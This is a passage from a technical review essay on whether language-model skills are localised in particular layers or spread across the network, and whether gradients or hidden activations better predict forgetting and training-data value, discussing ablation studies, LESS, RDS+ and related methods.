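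The pattern also changed with the model. On the key-value task, the older LLaMA-1 7B did worse when layer 8 or 10 was removed, as well as layers at the start. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered its score sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues link reasoning to the deeper layers, which fits their results for Qwen better than those for Llama. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, it was sensitive mainly to the loss of early and middle layers. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model scored higher and was slightly more robust to the loss of deep layers, but it was vulnerable at much the same layers.

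*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines how pruning affects explanations that mark which words in a text led to the model's answer. One test of such an explanation is to delete the marked words and measure how far the model's confidence falls. For Llama-2 on film reviews, removing four attention layers increased the fall from 0.108 to 0.233, but removing twelve eliminated it. On easy science questions, the fall stayed between 0.215 and 0.248. These changes did not necessarily follow the drops in accuracy, so a model can remain as accurate while the words behind its answers change.

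### Falcon-H1, a third at a time

Most of these experiments delete whole layers, which removes attention and the feed-forward network together. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) switched off only one kind of component in the first, middle or last third of the layers of Falcon-H1-0.5B. They could do this because the model has an unusual design, in which each of the 36 layers runs attention in parallel with a state-space component. Attention can access every earlier token individually, while a state-space component carries forward a running summary of fixed size.

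| Switched off | Third of the network | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | .568 | .400 |
| State-space | Early | .255 | .020 |
| State-space | Middle | .454 | .280 |
| State-space | Late | .538 | .160 |
| Attention | Early | .278 | .040 |
| Attention | Middle | .441 | .000 |
| Attention | Late | .553 | .260 |

Switching off the early state-space components caused the biggest drop in MMLU, from .568 to .255, which is the level of guessing. Switching off those in the middle third did much less harm, so this experiment doesn't support the view that the ability to answer knowledge questions sits mainly in the middle. Scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and a science test also fell to low levels when the early components were off, so the result doesn't show that knowledge is stored early either. The early components probably prepare the input for the rest of the network.

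Removing middle attention lowered the GSM8K score to zero, but early removals lowered it almost as far, to .020 and .040. Borobia and colleagues used only 50 problems for these ablations, so those two scores mean one and two correct answers, and the sample is too small to distinguish them from zero.

The comparison within the middle third is much more informative. Switching off attention or the state-space components there lowered the MMLU score by almost the same amount, to .441 and .454 respectively. But the model solved none of the 50 GSM8K maths problems without middle attention, and 14 without the middle state-space components. General damage can't easily explain that difference, so it suggests that whatever GSM8K requires is localised, at least to one kind of component in 12 of the 36 layers. As with the maths heads in Llama, however, middle attention might be retrieving the numbers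 rather than doing the arithmetic.

The table also has a result that fits the opposite view. Without the late state-space components, MMLU stayed at .538, but GSM8K fell from .400 to .160. The model's maths therefore also depended on components in the last third of the network, while its answers to knowledge questions mostly did not.

Borobia and colleagues tested small base models and didn't retrain them after the ablations, so a larger or retrained model might behave differently. They also found that changes in hidden activations correlated with the harm from removing a component at 0.55 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, another hybrid model, but only 0.27 in Falcon. Pruning methods that look for layers with little effect on the activations therefore rely on a useful but rough guide.

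### A skill added during training

All these studies examined skills the model already had, and nobody knows exactly what computation those skills require. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, avoided that problem by inventing two tasks and mixing examples of them into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

The comparison task uses 100 randomly chosen tokens with a secret order. Each example is two of these tokens followed by a label, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means that the first token ranks below the second. The models were trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the rest, so scoring well required learning the order.

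Huang and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden activations that encodes a token's rank. If a direction does encode rank, copying its value from one example into another should change the answer as if the token had changed. They found such a direction in the output of the first layer, and copying its value had the predicted effect 96% of the time. When they ablated the feed-forward networks one by one in three models, ablating the first had the largest effect on the answer.

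That skill is strongly localised, far from the middle of the network. The task may explain why. Looking up a token's rank requires no context, so the first feed-forward network is a natural place to do it.

The second task was addition that wraps around at 100, so that 60 plus 70 gives 30. The relevant patterns, periodic functions of the sum, appeared in the residual stream from the earlier layers to the last. This is weaker evidence that the skill is spread across layers than it sounds, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote to it. Both tasks are also far simpler than anything in GSM8K.

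The study also links gradients to what a model retains. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues picked the neurons with the largest gradients in the first feed-forward network, then measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from the task. A similarity of zero means the two gradients are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was close to zero, so ordinary training interfered less with the task. The larger model also retained more of what it had learned during the long gaps between batches containing the task.

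This supports the idea that gradients carry information about which skills last. But the gradients came from the first layer, chosen because of the ablation results, and the study doesn't test whether they predict retention better than activations do.

### Facts that run through many neurons

Facts seem to behave differently from the comparison task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined what individual feed-forward neurons add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

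For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the output towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact might therefore survive the loss of a layer because neurons at several depths can push towards the same answer, and their contributions add up in the residual stream.

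Being readable is therefore different from being concentrated. This distinction matters for other recent neuron research that might seem to count against skills being spread out. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that researchers can describe concisely. One test used a Qwen model that sends each token through a few specialised feed-forward networks. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected networks raised the loss by just 2.9%.

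inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. Both studies kept the most active neurons within each layer, so they show how few neurons a model can use for one token. They can't show that it could manage with few layers.

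### The localisers' reply

Researchers who favour localisation can accept most of this, because a model can spread a fact across many components and still rely on a few for a procedure. Several neurons may each supply part of the evidence that an answer is "John", so the model can lose some of them and still get it right. In a calculation, later steps need the result of an earlier one, so if only a few components carry out that earlier step, removing them makes the later steps fail.

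Some of the evidence for spreading fits this account well. Song and colleagues found that switching off certain single attention heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B cut GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while switching off most of the others in that layer had little effect. The five maths heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama and the loss of middle attention in Falcon also fit.

However, Qwen3-8B also needed layers 6 and 23 for GSM8K, and Falcon needed late state-space components as well as middle attention. To account for this, a localiser has to say that solving a word problem involves several concentrated steps at different depths. The skill as a whole is then spread across the network, even if each step isn't.

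Heavy pruning is a poor way to choose between these accounts. Suppose a skill depends on just five layers of a 32-layer model. Deleting eight layers at random would remove at least one of those five about 79% of the time. The skill would look fragile for most choices of layers, even though it doesn't depend on 27 of the 32.

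## The case that gradients say more about a skill than activations do

Deleting layers is a drastic way to damage a skill, whereas fine-tuning usually keeps every layer and shifts the weights over thousands of small steps. Predicting which skills survive fine-tuning requires a measurement that links a small change in the weights to a change in performance. The gradient does this by definition. A hidden activation shows what the model computed, but not how changing the weights would affect the result.

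So in theory gradients should predict forgetting better than activations, but the experimental evidence is weaker. In one study, gradients picked out many of the questions that models later forgot, but the researchers didn't test activations on the same questions. Two other studies compared gradients with the model's own activations and got mixed results, but neither measured retention.

### What one training step does to an old example

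Suppose a model already answers an old question correctly, and we train it on a new one. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the loss on the two questions, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training on the new question changes the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the loss on the old question changes by roughly the dot product of the old gradient and that change:

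$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the new question also lowers the loss on the old one. If they oppose each other, the old loss rises, and after enough such steps the model may get the old question wrong. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the same formula for sets of questions, using the average gradient of each set.

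The dot product is a sum with one term for every weight, so we can group the terms by layer:

$$g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} = \sum_\ell g^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}}\cdot g^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}} .$$

A layer with a negative term pushes the old loss up, and a layer with a positive term pushes it down. The formula doesn't determine which layers have the largest terms, so researchers have to measure that.

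For a single linear map and a single token, as we saw earlier, the dot product is the similarity of the activations $h$ times the similarity of the errors $d$, so

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,(h_{\text{old}}\cdot h_{\text{new}})\,(d_{\text{old}}\cdot d_{\text{new}}) .$$

Anyone who compares only the activations leaves out the error factor.

That factor can decide the outcome, as when two questions produce the same activation, $(1, 0)$, at some linear map inside the network. The error passed back from later layers is $(1, -1)$ for the old question and $(-1, 1)$ for the new one. The activation similarity is 1 and the error similarity is $-2$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the loss on the old question changes by $-0.1 \times 1 \times (-2) = 0.2$.

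We can check this by following the weights. The new question's gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the step adds 0.1 to the top-left weight and subtracts 0.1 from the one below it. The map's output for the old question then moves by $(0.1, -0.1)$. Given an error of $(1, -1)$, that raises the old loss by $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$.

If the new question's error had been $(1, -1)$ instead, the old loss would have fallen by 0.2. The activations are identical in both cases, so we also need the errors to tell whether the new question helps or harms the old one. Activations alone can still rule out interference at a given map. If the two activations were at right angles, their dot product would be zero, and training this map on the new question would not affect the old one, whatever the errors were.

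### How far the formula reaches

The formula holds only for small steps. Suppose a model gives "837" and "827" a probability of 0.5 each, and its last activation is $(2, 1)$. We train it towards "837" and measure its loss on another question with the same activation but the answer "827". With a step of size 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.25, and it actually rises by 0.28. With a step of size 1, the formula predicts a rise of 2.5, and the actual rise is 4.3. Each step of fine-tuning may be small, but there are many of them, and the gradients change along the way.

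The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers more often use Adam or AdamW, which rescale each entry of the gradient using a record of earlier gradients. Yang and colleagues show that the formula still works if we replace $g_{\text{new}}$ with the optimiser's actual update. However, we generally can't then split the result into activation similarity and error similarity, because rescaling the entries one by one breaks up the outer product.

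Real examples also have many tokens, so for a linear map the dot product of two gradients is a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$\sum_{i,j} (h_{\text{old},i}\cdot h_{\text{new},j})\,(d_{\text{old},i}\cdot d_{\text{new},j}),$$

where $i$ and $j$ now number the tokens. Two texts of 50 tokens each have 2,500 pairs, some of which may help while others harm. If researchers average each text's activations before comparing them, they lose track of which activation went with which error.

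Finally, the gradient is close to zero for examples the model has learned well, so the formula predicts almost no change in their loss. This prediction may hold for the next training step but fail over the next thousand, because the gradient grows as the model becomes less confident. Researchers often scale all gradients to the same length to compare their directions, but then a tiny gradient whose direction is mostly noise counts as much as a large one.

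### A test on questions that models forgot

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1B to 7B parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), science (ARC-C) and common sense (CSQA). They called the questions a model got right its mastered set, and trained the model on the ones it got wrong. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, learned 127 of the 454 MMLU questions it had missed, but forgot 193 of the 1,101 it had answered correctly.

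The researchers then took the mastered questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions and ranked them by how negative the dot product was. The table shows the percentage of questions each model forgot in the least opposed third and in the most opposed third.

| Model | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.4 / 48.9 | 20.6 / 62.8 | 1.0 / 23.2 | 3.7 / 38.1 |
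| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 / 37.9 | 0.0 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 56.4 | 0.0 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 / 36.0 | 1.2 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 42.2 | 6.6 / 100 | 10.1 / 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 12.6 | 0.4 / 25.9 | 0.0 / 13.6 |

The models forgot more of the strongly opposed questions in all 20 cases, and the difference was small in only one. The size of the dot product matters much more than its sign. For Qwen2.5 3B on MMLU, the reported percentages imply that about 930 of the 970 mastered questions had opposed gradients. The model forgot only 126 questions, and 118 of those were in the most opposed third.

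The result fits the formula well, but I think it could have a simpler explanation. The dot product depends on the length of the old gradient as well as its direction, and the gradient is longer when the model is less sure of its answer. Those uncertain answers are also the ones we would expect a model to forget most easily. A ranking by confidence alone might have worked nearly as well, but Yang and colleagues don't report one, or a ranking by activation similarity. They measured forgetting directly, but they didn't test whether gradients predict it better than activations.

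Their second experiment is better evidence that the direction of the gradient matters. For each weight, they multiplied the average gradient on the mastered questions by the average gradient on the training questions. If the product was negative, training that weight would tend to raise the loss on the mastered questions, so they froze it. This froze roughly half to three-quarters of the weights.

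With the gradients of all the mastered questions available, this method reduced forgetting to zero in all 20 cases, but the researchers measured forgetting on the same questions they had used to choose the weights. In a harder test with Qwen2.5 1.5B, they chose the weights using about half of the mastered questions and measured forgetting on the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget 26.0% of the held-out MMLU questions, compared with 10.9% when they froze the conflicting weights. On MedQA, the figures were 50.4% and 11.6%. With those weights frozen, the model learned at least as many new questions as with ordinary fine-tuning, so it didn't forget less simply because it had trained less. Mixing the available mastered questions into the training data, a standard remedy, protected the held-out questions less well and taught the model fewer new ones.

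Which weights conflict also depends on the task and changes during training. After training on MMLU, the number of weights that helped both old and new questions fell by 12.1% for MMLU but rose by 20.8% for MedQA. A gradient measured before fine-tuning can therefore go out of date, and no fixed set of weights seems safe to train.

### Grouping predictions by skill

The formula concerns pairs of examples, but gradients might also show more broadly which examples rely on the same skill. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should be large for the same weights, so grouping predictions by gradient might produce a list of the model's skills.

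Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to identify skills from gradients in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They proposed that models learn in discrete units, or quanta, each of which might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. To look for these units, they used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting its token vectors. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above about 90%, computed the gradient for each one and scaled all the gradients to the same length. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

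Many of the 400 clusters looked like coherent skills. In one, the model was continuing numerical sequences, and the correct number varied between examples. In most clusters, the model was predicting the same token throughout, usually for similar reasons.

Some of that agreement is built into the method. At the output, the error is always largest at the correct token, so two predictions of the same token start with similar errors, whatever computation produced them. The sequence cluster is more convincing because its tokens vary.

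Michaud and colleagues describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable. It assumes that each prediction uses a single skill, which they consider unrealistic. Their theory predicted that cluster sizes would fall from largest to smallest with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it. They didn't cluster the same tokens by their activations or measure retention, so their work shows that gradients contain information about skills, but not that activations contain less.

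In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of grouping examples whose skills were known in advance. They used logic puzzles in which each variable is 0 or 1. A short version might state that a is 1, b is the opposite of a, and c equals b, then ask for c. The full puzzles have a chain of five variables, and the researchers treated finding each one as a separate skill. They clustered 500 puzzles and checked how well the clusters matched the skills.

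| What the clustering used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last-token embedding, pretrained model | 24.8% |
| Average-token embedding, pretrained model | 25.2% |
| Embedding from a separate text model, Sentence-BERT | 23.9% |
| Last-token embedding, after training on the puzzles | 38.4% |
| Losses over 10 training runs | 61.0% |

Random grouping would score a little over 20%, so the pretrained model's embeddings were almost useless here. For the last method, Chen and colleagues trained the model ten times on different mixtures of the skills. They recorded the loss on every puzzle at 120 points in each run, which gave each puzzle a list of 1,200 losses.

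According to the first-order formula, each small change in a puzzle's loss depends roughly on the dot product between that puzzle's gradient and the update from the latest training batch. A list of the puzzle's losses is therefore an indirect record of how its gradient lined up with many different updates. Puzzles that need the same skill should have similar records.

I think the gap between 38.4% and 61.0% is weak evidence, because the losses came from ten training runs and the activations came from only one model, which may also have lacked most of the skills. In the paper's main experiment, models trained by random sampling for the same number of steps scored between 48% and 58% on four of the five skills, where guessing gives 50%. If the model that the activations came from was similar, they could hardly have separated skills it hadn't learned. The study didn't measure whether the skills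 survived later training.

### Gradients and activations of the same neurons

A fairer comparison uses gradients and activations from the same model for the same task. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) does this with the neurons in feed-forward networks. Its gradients measure how the probability of an answer changes with a neuron's activation, whereas those in the forgetting formula measure how the loss changes with a weight.

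They first raised and lowered the activations of randomly chosen neurons while a model answered factual questions, such as which city is the capital of Japan. Within a moderate range, the probability of the right answer usually changed along an almost straight line. This was true of more than 90% of the neurons tested in six of the seven models, and of 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope of the line is the neuron's empirical gradient. Measuring every slope this way would take far too long, so they estimated the slopes from backpropagation gradients, reversing the sign when a neuron's activation was negative.

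They then built a probe from these estimates. For each neuron, the probe compares the gradients for all the candidate answers. Some neurons have their highest gradient for the correct answer on most of the training questions, and others have their lowest. The probe keeps the most consistent neurons, each of which votes on new questions. It computes a gradient for every candidate, so it avoids a common problem with gradients, which is needing the correct answer in advance.

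The activation probe used for comparison follows Wang and colleagues' skill-neuron method. The table shows each probe's average accuracy over the four models for which Zhao and colleagues report both.

| Task | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names (NER) | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| Topics of news stories (Agnews) | 86.2% | 76.1% |
| Spotting paraphrases (PAWS) | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 71.1% | 72.1% |
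| Spotting made-up content (HaluEval) | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Facts in several languages (mLAMA) | 69.0% | 69.4% |

Activations did better in all four models on news topics, paraphrases and made-up content. Gradients did better in three of the four on common-sense questions and on facts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that gradients are better suited to tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. They suggest that models learn simple linguistic knowledge thoroughly during pretraining but learn more complex knowledge less fully, so the complex knowledge shows up better in the gradients.

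That explanation is possible, but the average differences on those two tasks are one point or less, and one point is about ten of the roughly 1,000 questions in each test. The ten-point lead for activations on news topics is much harder to attribute to chance. That lead also doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that activation probes struggle when there are more than two possible answers, because the news test has four topics.

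The gradient probe might do better with more accurate slope estimates, since the estimated slopes had correlations of only 0.59 to 0.81 with the measured ones in these four models. Still, the gradients had no general advantage in this direct comparison with the model's own activations. The comparison tested whether a probe could find the right answer in an unchanged model, and didn't measure retention.

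The gradient probe also gives little support to the idea that a skill sits in a few neurons. In Llama2-7B, the researchers ranked all the feed-forward neurons by how useful they were for a task, then built probes from one small group after another, moving down the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing, though this shows only which neurons a probe can read the skill from.

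### Judging training data by its gradients

Researchers also use gradients to predict what a model will learn from a set of examples. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) start from the same first-order formula in *Prismatic Synthesis*. If a training example helps with a test question when their gradients are similar, then a dataset with many different gradients should help with a wider range of questions.

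Their measure, G-Vendi, estimates how many distinct directions the gradients in a dataset cover. They compute the gradient of each example in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, compress it to 1,024 numbers and use gradients scaled to length 1. For $n$ examples, they form the matrix $K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j / n$ and calculate

$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

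where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. If all the gradients are the same, the score is 1. If half of them point in one direction and half in another at right angles to it, two eigenvalues are 0.5, the rest are zero and the score is 2.

Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on subsets of synthetic data and tested them on benchmarks unlike the training data. G-Vendi explained about 80% of the variation in performance ($R^2$ = 0.823 for maths and 0.791 for judging whether one sentence follows from another). Computing the same diversity score from a separate 7B model's text embeddings instead of gradients gave $R^2$ values of 0.659 and 0.622.

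A further experiment suggests that the embedding score did not capture variety in reasoning. Jung and colleagues generated one set of maths problems from many seed problems but few personas (short descriptions of people, used to vary the wording and topic), which gave it more varied reasoning. They generated another from few seed problems but many personas, which gave it more varied topics. With 10,000 examples from each set, models trained on the first reached 55% of a reference model's accuracy, compared with 38% for the second. G-Vendi ranked the sets in the same order as the models' accuracy, at 63 and 52, but the embedding score reversed them, at 22 and 24.

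So gradients captured a kind of similarity between maths problems that text embeddings missed. But these embeddings, which measure what a text is about, came from an outside model. The hidden activations of the model that supplied the gradients might, like the gradients, distinguish one method of solving a problem from another. The study measured how well models handled new tests, not whether they kept their old skills.

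Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, included both kinds of comparison. They wanted to choose training examples for a particular task from a pool of about 198,000, given a few examples of the task. They measured similarity in three ways:

- LESS compares a task example's gradient with the update that Adam would make for a candidate example. It averages the result over several points in a short LoRA training run.
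- RDS+ compares the model's own hidden states, averaged over all the tokens with more weight on later ones.
- EMBED compares text embeddings from a separate model, GTR-T5.

They sorted the pool into ten bands, from most to least similar to the task, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the task examples rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest in all five tasks. With the other two methods, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. On the BBH reasoning tasks, for example, the band that RDS+ ranked least similar gave the lowest loss.

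This is the clearest advantage for gradients over a model's own activations in any of these studies, and we would expect it from the first-order formula. LESS estimates how much a training example will lower the loss on the task examples, which is the loss Nayak and colleagues measured. Averaged hidden states don't estimate that reduction, although a different layer or a trained probe might have done better than this average.

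The advantage was much less reliable on test scores. In the closest band, EMBED led to better scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. With the best 500 to 10,000 examples from the whole pool instead, LESS scored highest on three tasks, and RDS+ did best on school maths problems. With a newer pool called Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat LESS on hard reasoning, coding and maths. LESS stayed ahead on questions in several languages, and its distances still tracked the loss.

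The gap between loss and test scores may be partly due to how few examples represented each task. The maths task had only eight, while the test had 1,319 questions. A method can select data that lowers the loss on eight worked solutions without making the model much better at maths in general.

Nayak and colleagues measured how well models learned a target task, but not what they forgot. The same formula applies to both learning and forgetting, so one could use LESS to look for training examples that would harm an old skill. Its advantage on loss carried over inconsistently to scores on the target tasks, so it is uncertain whether it would carry over to retention scores.

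Nayak and colleagues chose data for Llama 2 7B using the gradients of smaller models. On three of the five tasks, some of these choices worked better at larger data sizes than those based on Llama's own gradients. Even the gradients of models with 135 million parameters were useful for choosing data. Jung and colleagues also relied on a small substitute model. Some of what gradients capture therefore seems to be a property of the examples that holds across models. The gradients of the model being trained may matter more for forgetting, because two models can answer the same question correctly using different weights.

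## The case that hidden activations are enough

Computing a gradient takes about three times as many operations as computing a hidden activation. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the common estimate that a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read a token, and about $6N$ per token for a training step, which also works backwards from the error. Unlike a hidden activation, a gradient also requires a target answer.

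Gradients carry an extra factor, the error, but someone who favours activations can doubt that it is worth the extra computation. They can also argue that activations have often looked weak because researchers took them from the wrong layer or the wrong tokens. This argument has fairly good support for choosing training data, but it is untested for predicting which skills survive training, because none of the studies below measured forgetting.

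### The last layer is often the wrong one

Researchers who want one vector for a whole text usually take it from the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the last layer with every other layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, which involve classifying, grouping and ranking texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which uses state-space components instead of attention. On nearly every task, an earlier layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

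Luck wouldn't explain why the layers that outperform the last layer are so often near the middle, or a gain of 16%. It could explain why one layer sometimes does better than the last, because there are so many to choose from.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the model's training task, while the middle layers drop noise and keep the broader meaning. They offer three kinds of measure to support this. The first is entropy, which shows how many directions a prompt's token vectors spread over. It uses the same eigenvalue formula as G-Vendi, the diversity score from the last section, but without the final exponential and with token vectors in place of gradients. The second is curvature, the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. The third tests whether a vector stays much the same after small changes to the text, such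 as swapped letters.

In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. In the 410-million-parameter version, all the measures were strongly related to task scores across layers. But BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and its middle layers still outperform its last layer, so compression can't fully explain why middle layers do better.

This study supports one part of the claim about middle-layer gradients, that the middle layers are informative, but only for activations and for tasks that depend mostly on a text's topic. A comparison that uses last-layer activations therefore probably understates what activations can do.

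The size of that handicap in data selection is less clear. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, chose 70,000 training examples from 2 million for Ling-mini-2.0, a 16B model. With RDS+, the last-layer method that Nayak and colleagues compared with gradients, the model averaged 82.6% on four tests, the same as with randomly chosen data. The average rose to 83.3% when they took vectors from several of the last layers, compressed each one and joined them into a vector of the original length.

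However, Shu and colleagues got 84.0% from the last layer alone by whitening its vectors, which means rescaling them so that no direction dominates. The last layer may therefore contain enough information for this purpose, but in a form that ordinary cosine similarity captures poorly. They didn't test the middle layers separately or include a gradient method.

### LESS against hidden states

The best-known gradient method for choosing training data is LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, built on the first-order formula from the last section. It has four steps:

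1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs (passes through the data), and save a copy after each.
2. In each copy, compute every candidate's gradient for the LoRA matrices and convert it into $\Gamma$, the update that the Adam optimiser would make.
3. Compress each result to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors.
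4. Compare each candidate $z$ with the average gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ of a few examples of the target task, and keep the candidates with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \eta_i \cos\big(g_{\text{task}}(\theta_i),\ \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th saved copy of the model and $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. Xia and colleagues use the cosine because a plain dot product would favour short answers. An example's gradient is an average over its answer's tokens, and this average tends to have a smaller norm when the answer is long.

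Computing the gradients for about 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one A100 processor. When Xia and colleagues took gradients from Llama 2 7B without the initial fine-tuning, the data they selected led to an average score of 46.2% on three tests, barely above the 46.0% from random data. The full method, which includes that fine-tuning, reached 49.3%. So gradients can also look useless if researchers compute them the wrong way.

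Xia and colleagues also tried using hidden activations to select data, taking only the final layer's vector for the last token. This method did worse than random selection on all three tests. On TyDiQA, which has questions in several languages, this method scored 46.8%, compared with 52.7% for random data and 56.2% for LESS.

Ivison and colleagues got the opposite ranking with RDS+. This method also uses the last layer, but takes a weighted average over all the tokens. Later tokens get more weight because they can draw on more of the text. In a text of four tokens, for example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For each of seven tests, they chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained Llama 2 7B on them.

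| Test | Random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 17.2 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 41.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA (several languages) | 52.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (programming) | 27.0 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 83.5 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 18.4 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

Most of RDS+'s two-point lead comes from the programming test, which has only 148 problems and on which LESS did much worse than randomly selected data. Without that test, RDS+ leads by about half a point. On the three tests that Xia and colleagues used (MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH), LESS is ahead, averaging 48.7 to 47.3. The LESS and RDS+ scores also come from single training runs. The results are good evidence that hidden states can compete with LESS, but weak evidence that they are better.

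Averaging over tokens doesn't explain the reversal either. When Ivison and colleagues used only the final token, as Xia and colleagues had, the average score was 45.4, still above that of LESS. The two studies also differed in their tests, their candidate data and their rule for choosing examples. Xia and colleagues took the candidates with the highest similarity to any part of the task. Ivison and colleagues cycled through the task examples, choosing the closest remaining candidate for each in turn. When Nayak and colleagues tried both rules with LESS, cycling through the task examples worked better for selecting small sets.

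Another test weakens the argument that activations don't need answers. RDS+ normally uses each example's prompt and answer together. With prompts alone, its average fell to 43.2, below LESS. With answers alone, it was 45.1. Activations can work without answers, but in this experiment they outperformed gradients only when answers were included.

The stronger argument for RDS+ is that it needs little compute per candidate, which allows a larger search. When Ivison and colleagues gave it all 5.8 million candidates, still choosing 10,000 for each test, its average rose from 46.4 to 50.5. They didn't have enough compute to run LESS on that pool, because it would have had to compute gradients three times for every example. The two methods didn't get equal compute, though. By their formulas, LESS uses 4.5 times as much compute per candidate, so the compute needed to run LESS on 200,000 examples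 would be enough to run RDS+ on 900,000. Searching 5.8 million takes about six times as much compute as that.

As with gradients, RDS+ worked fairly well when the activations came from a model other than the one being trained. Ivison and colleagues used eight models to choose data for eight others, or for themselves. The trained models' average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0, depending on which model chose the data.

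### Finding skills without naming them

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) looks for a model's skills in its activations, without deciding in advance what those skills are. Data selection usually starts with examples of a task that someone has already named.

The researchers ran Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B on a pool of 50,000 worked maths solutions. For each token, they joined the hidden activations from all the layers into one long vector, and they averaged these vectors over the solution. For Llama, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, that makes 131,072 numbers per solution. They applied principal component analysis to these averages, which finds the direction along which the solutions differ most, then the direction of greatest difference at right angles to the first, and so on.

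To interpret a direction, Kang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe the solutions at its two ends. Llama's first direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about things like graphs. Qwen's first direction also had symbolic calculus at one end, but it had proofs about game strategies at the other. Kang and colleagues call each end a skill, though many are closer to a style of solution, such as "short arithmetic answers" or "long rigorous proofs".

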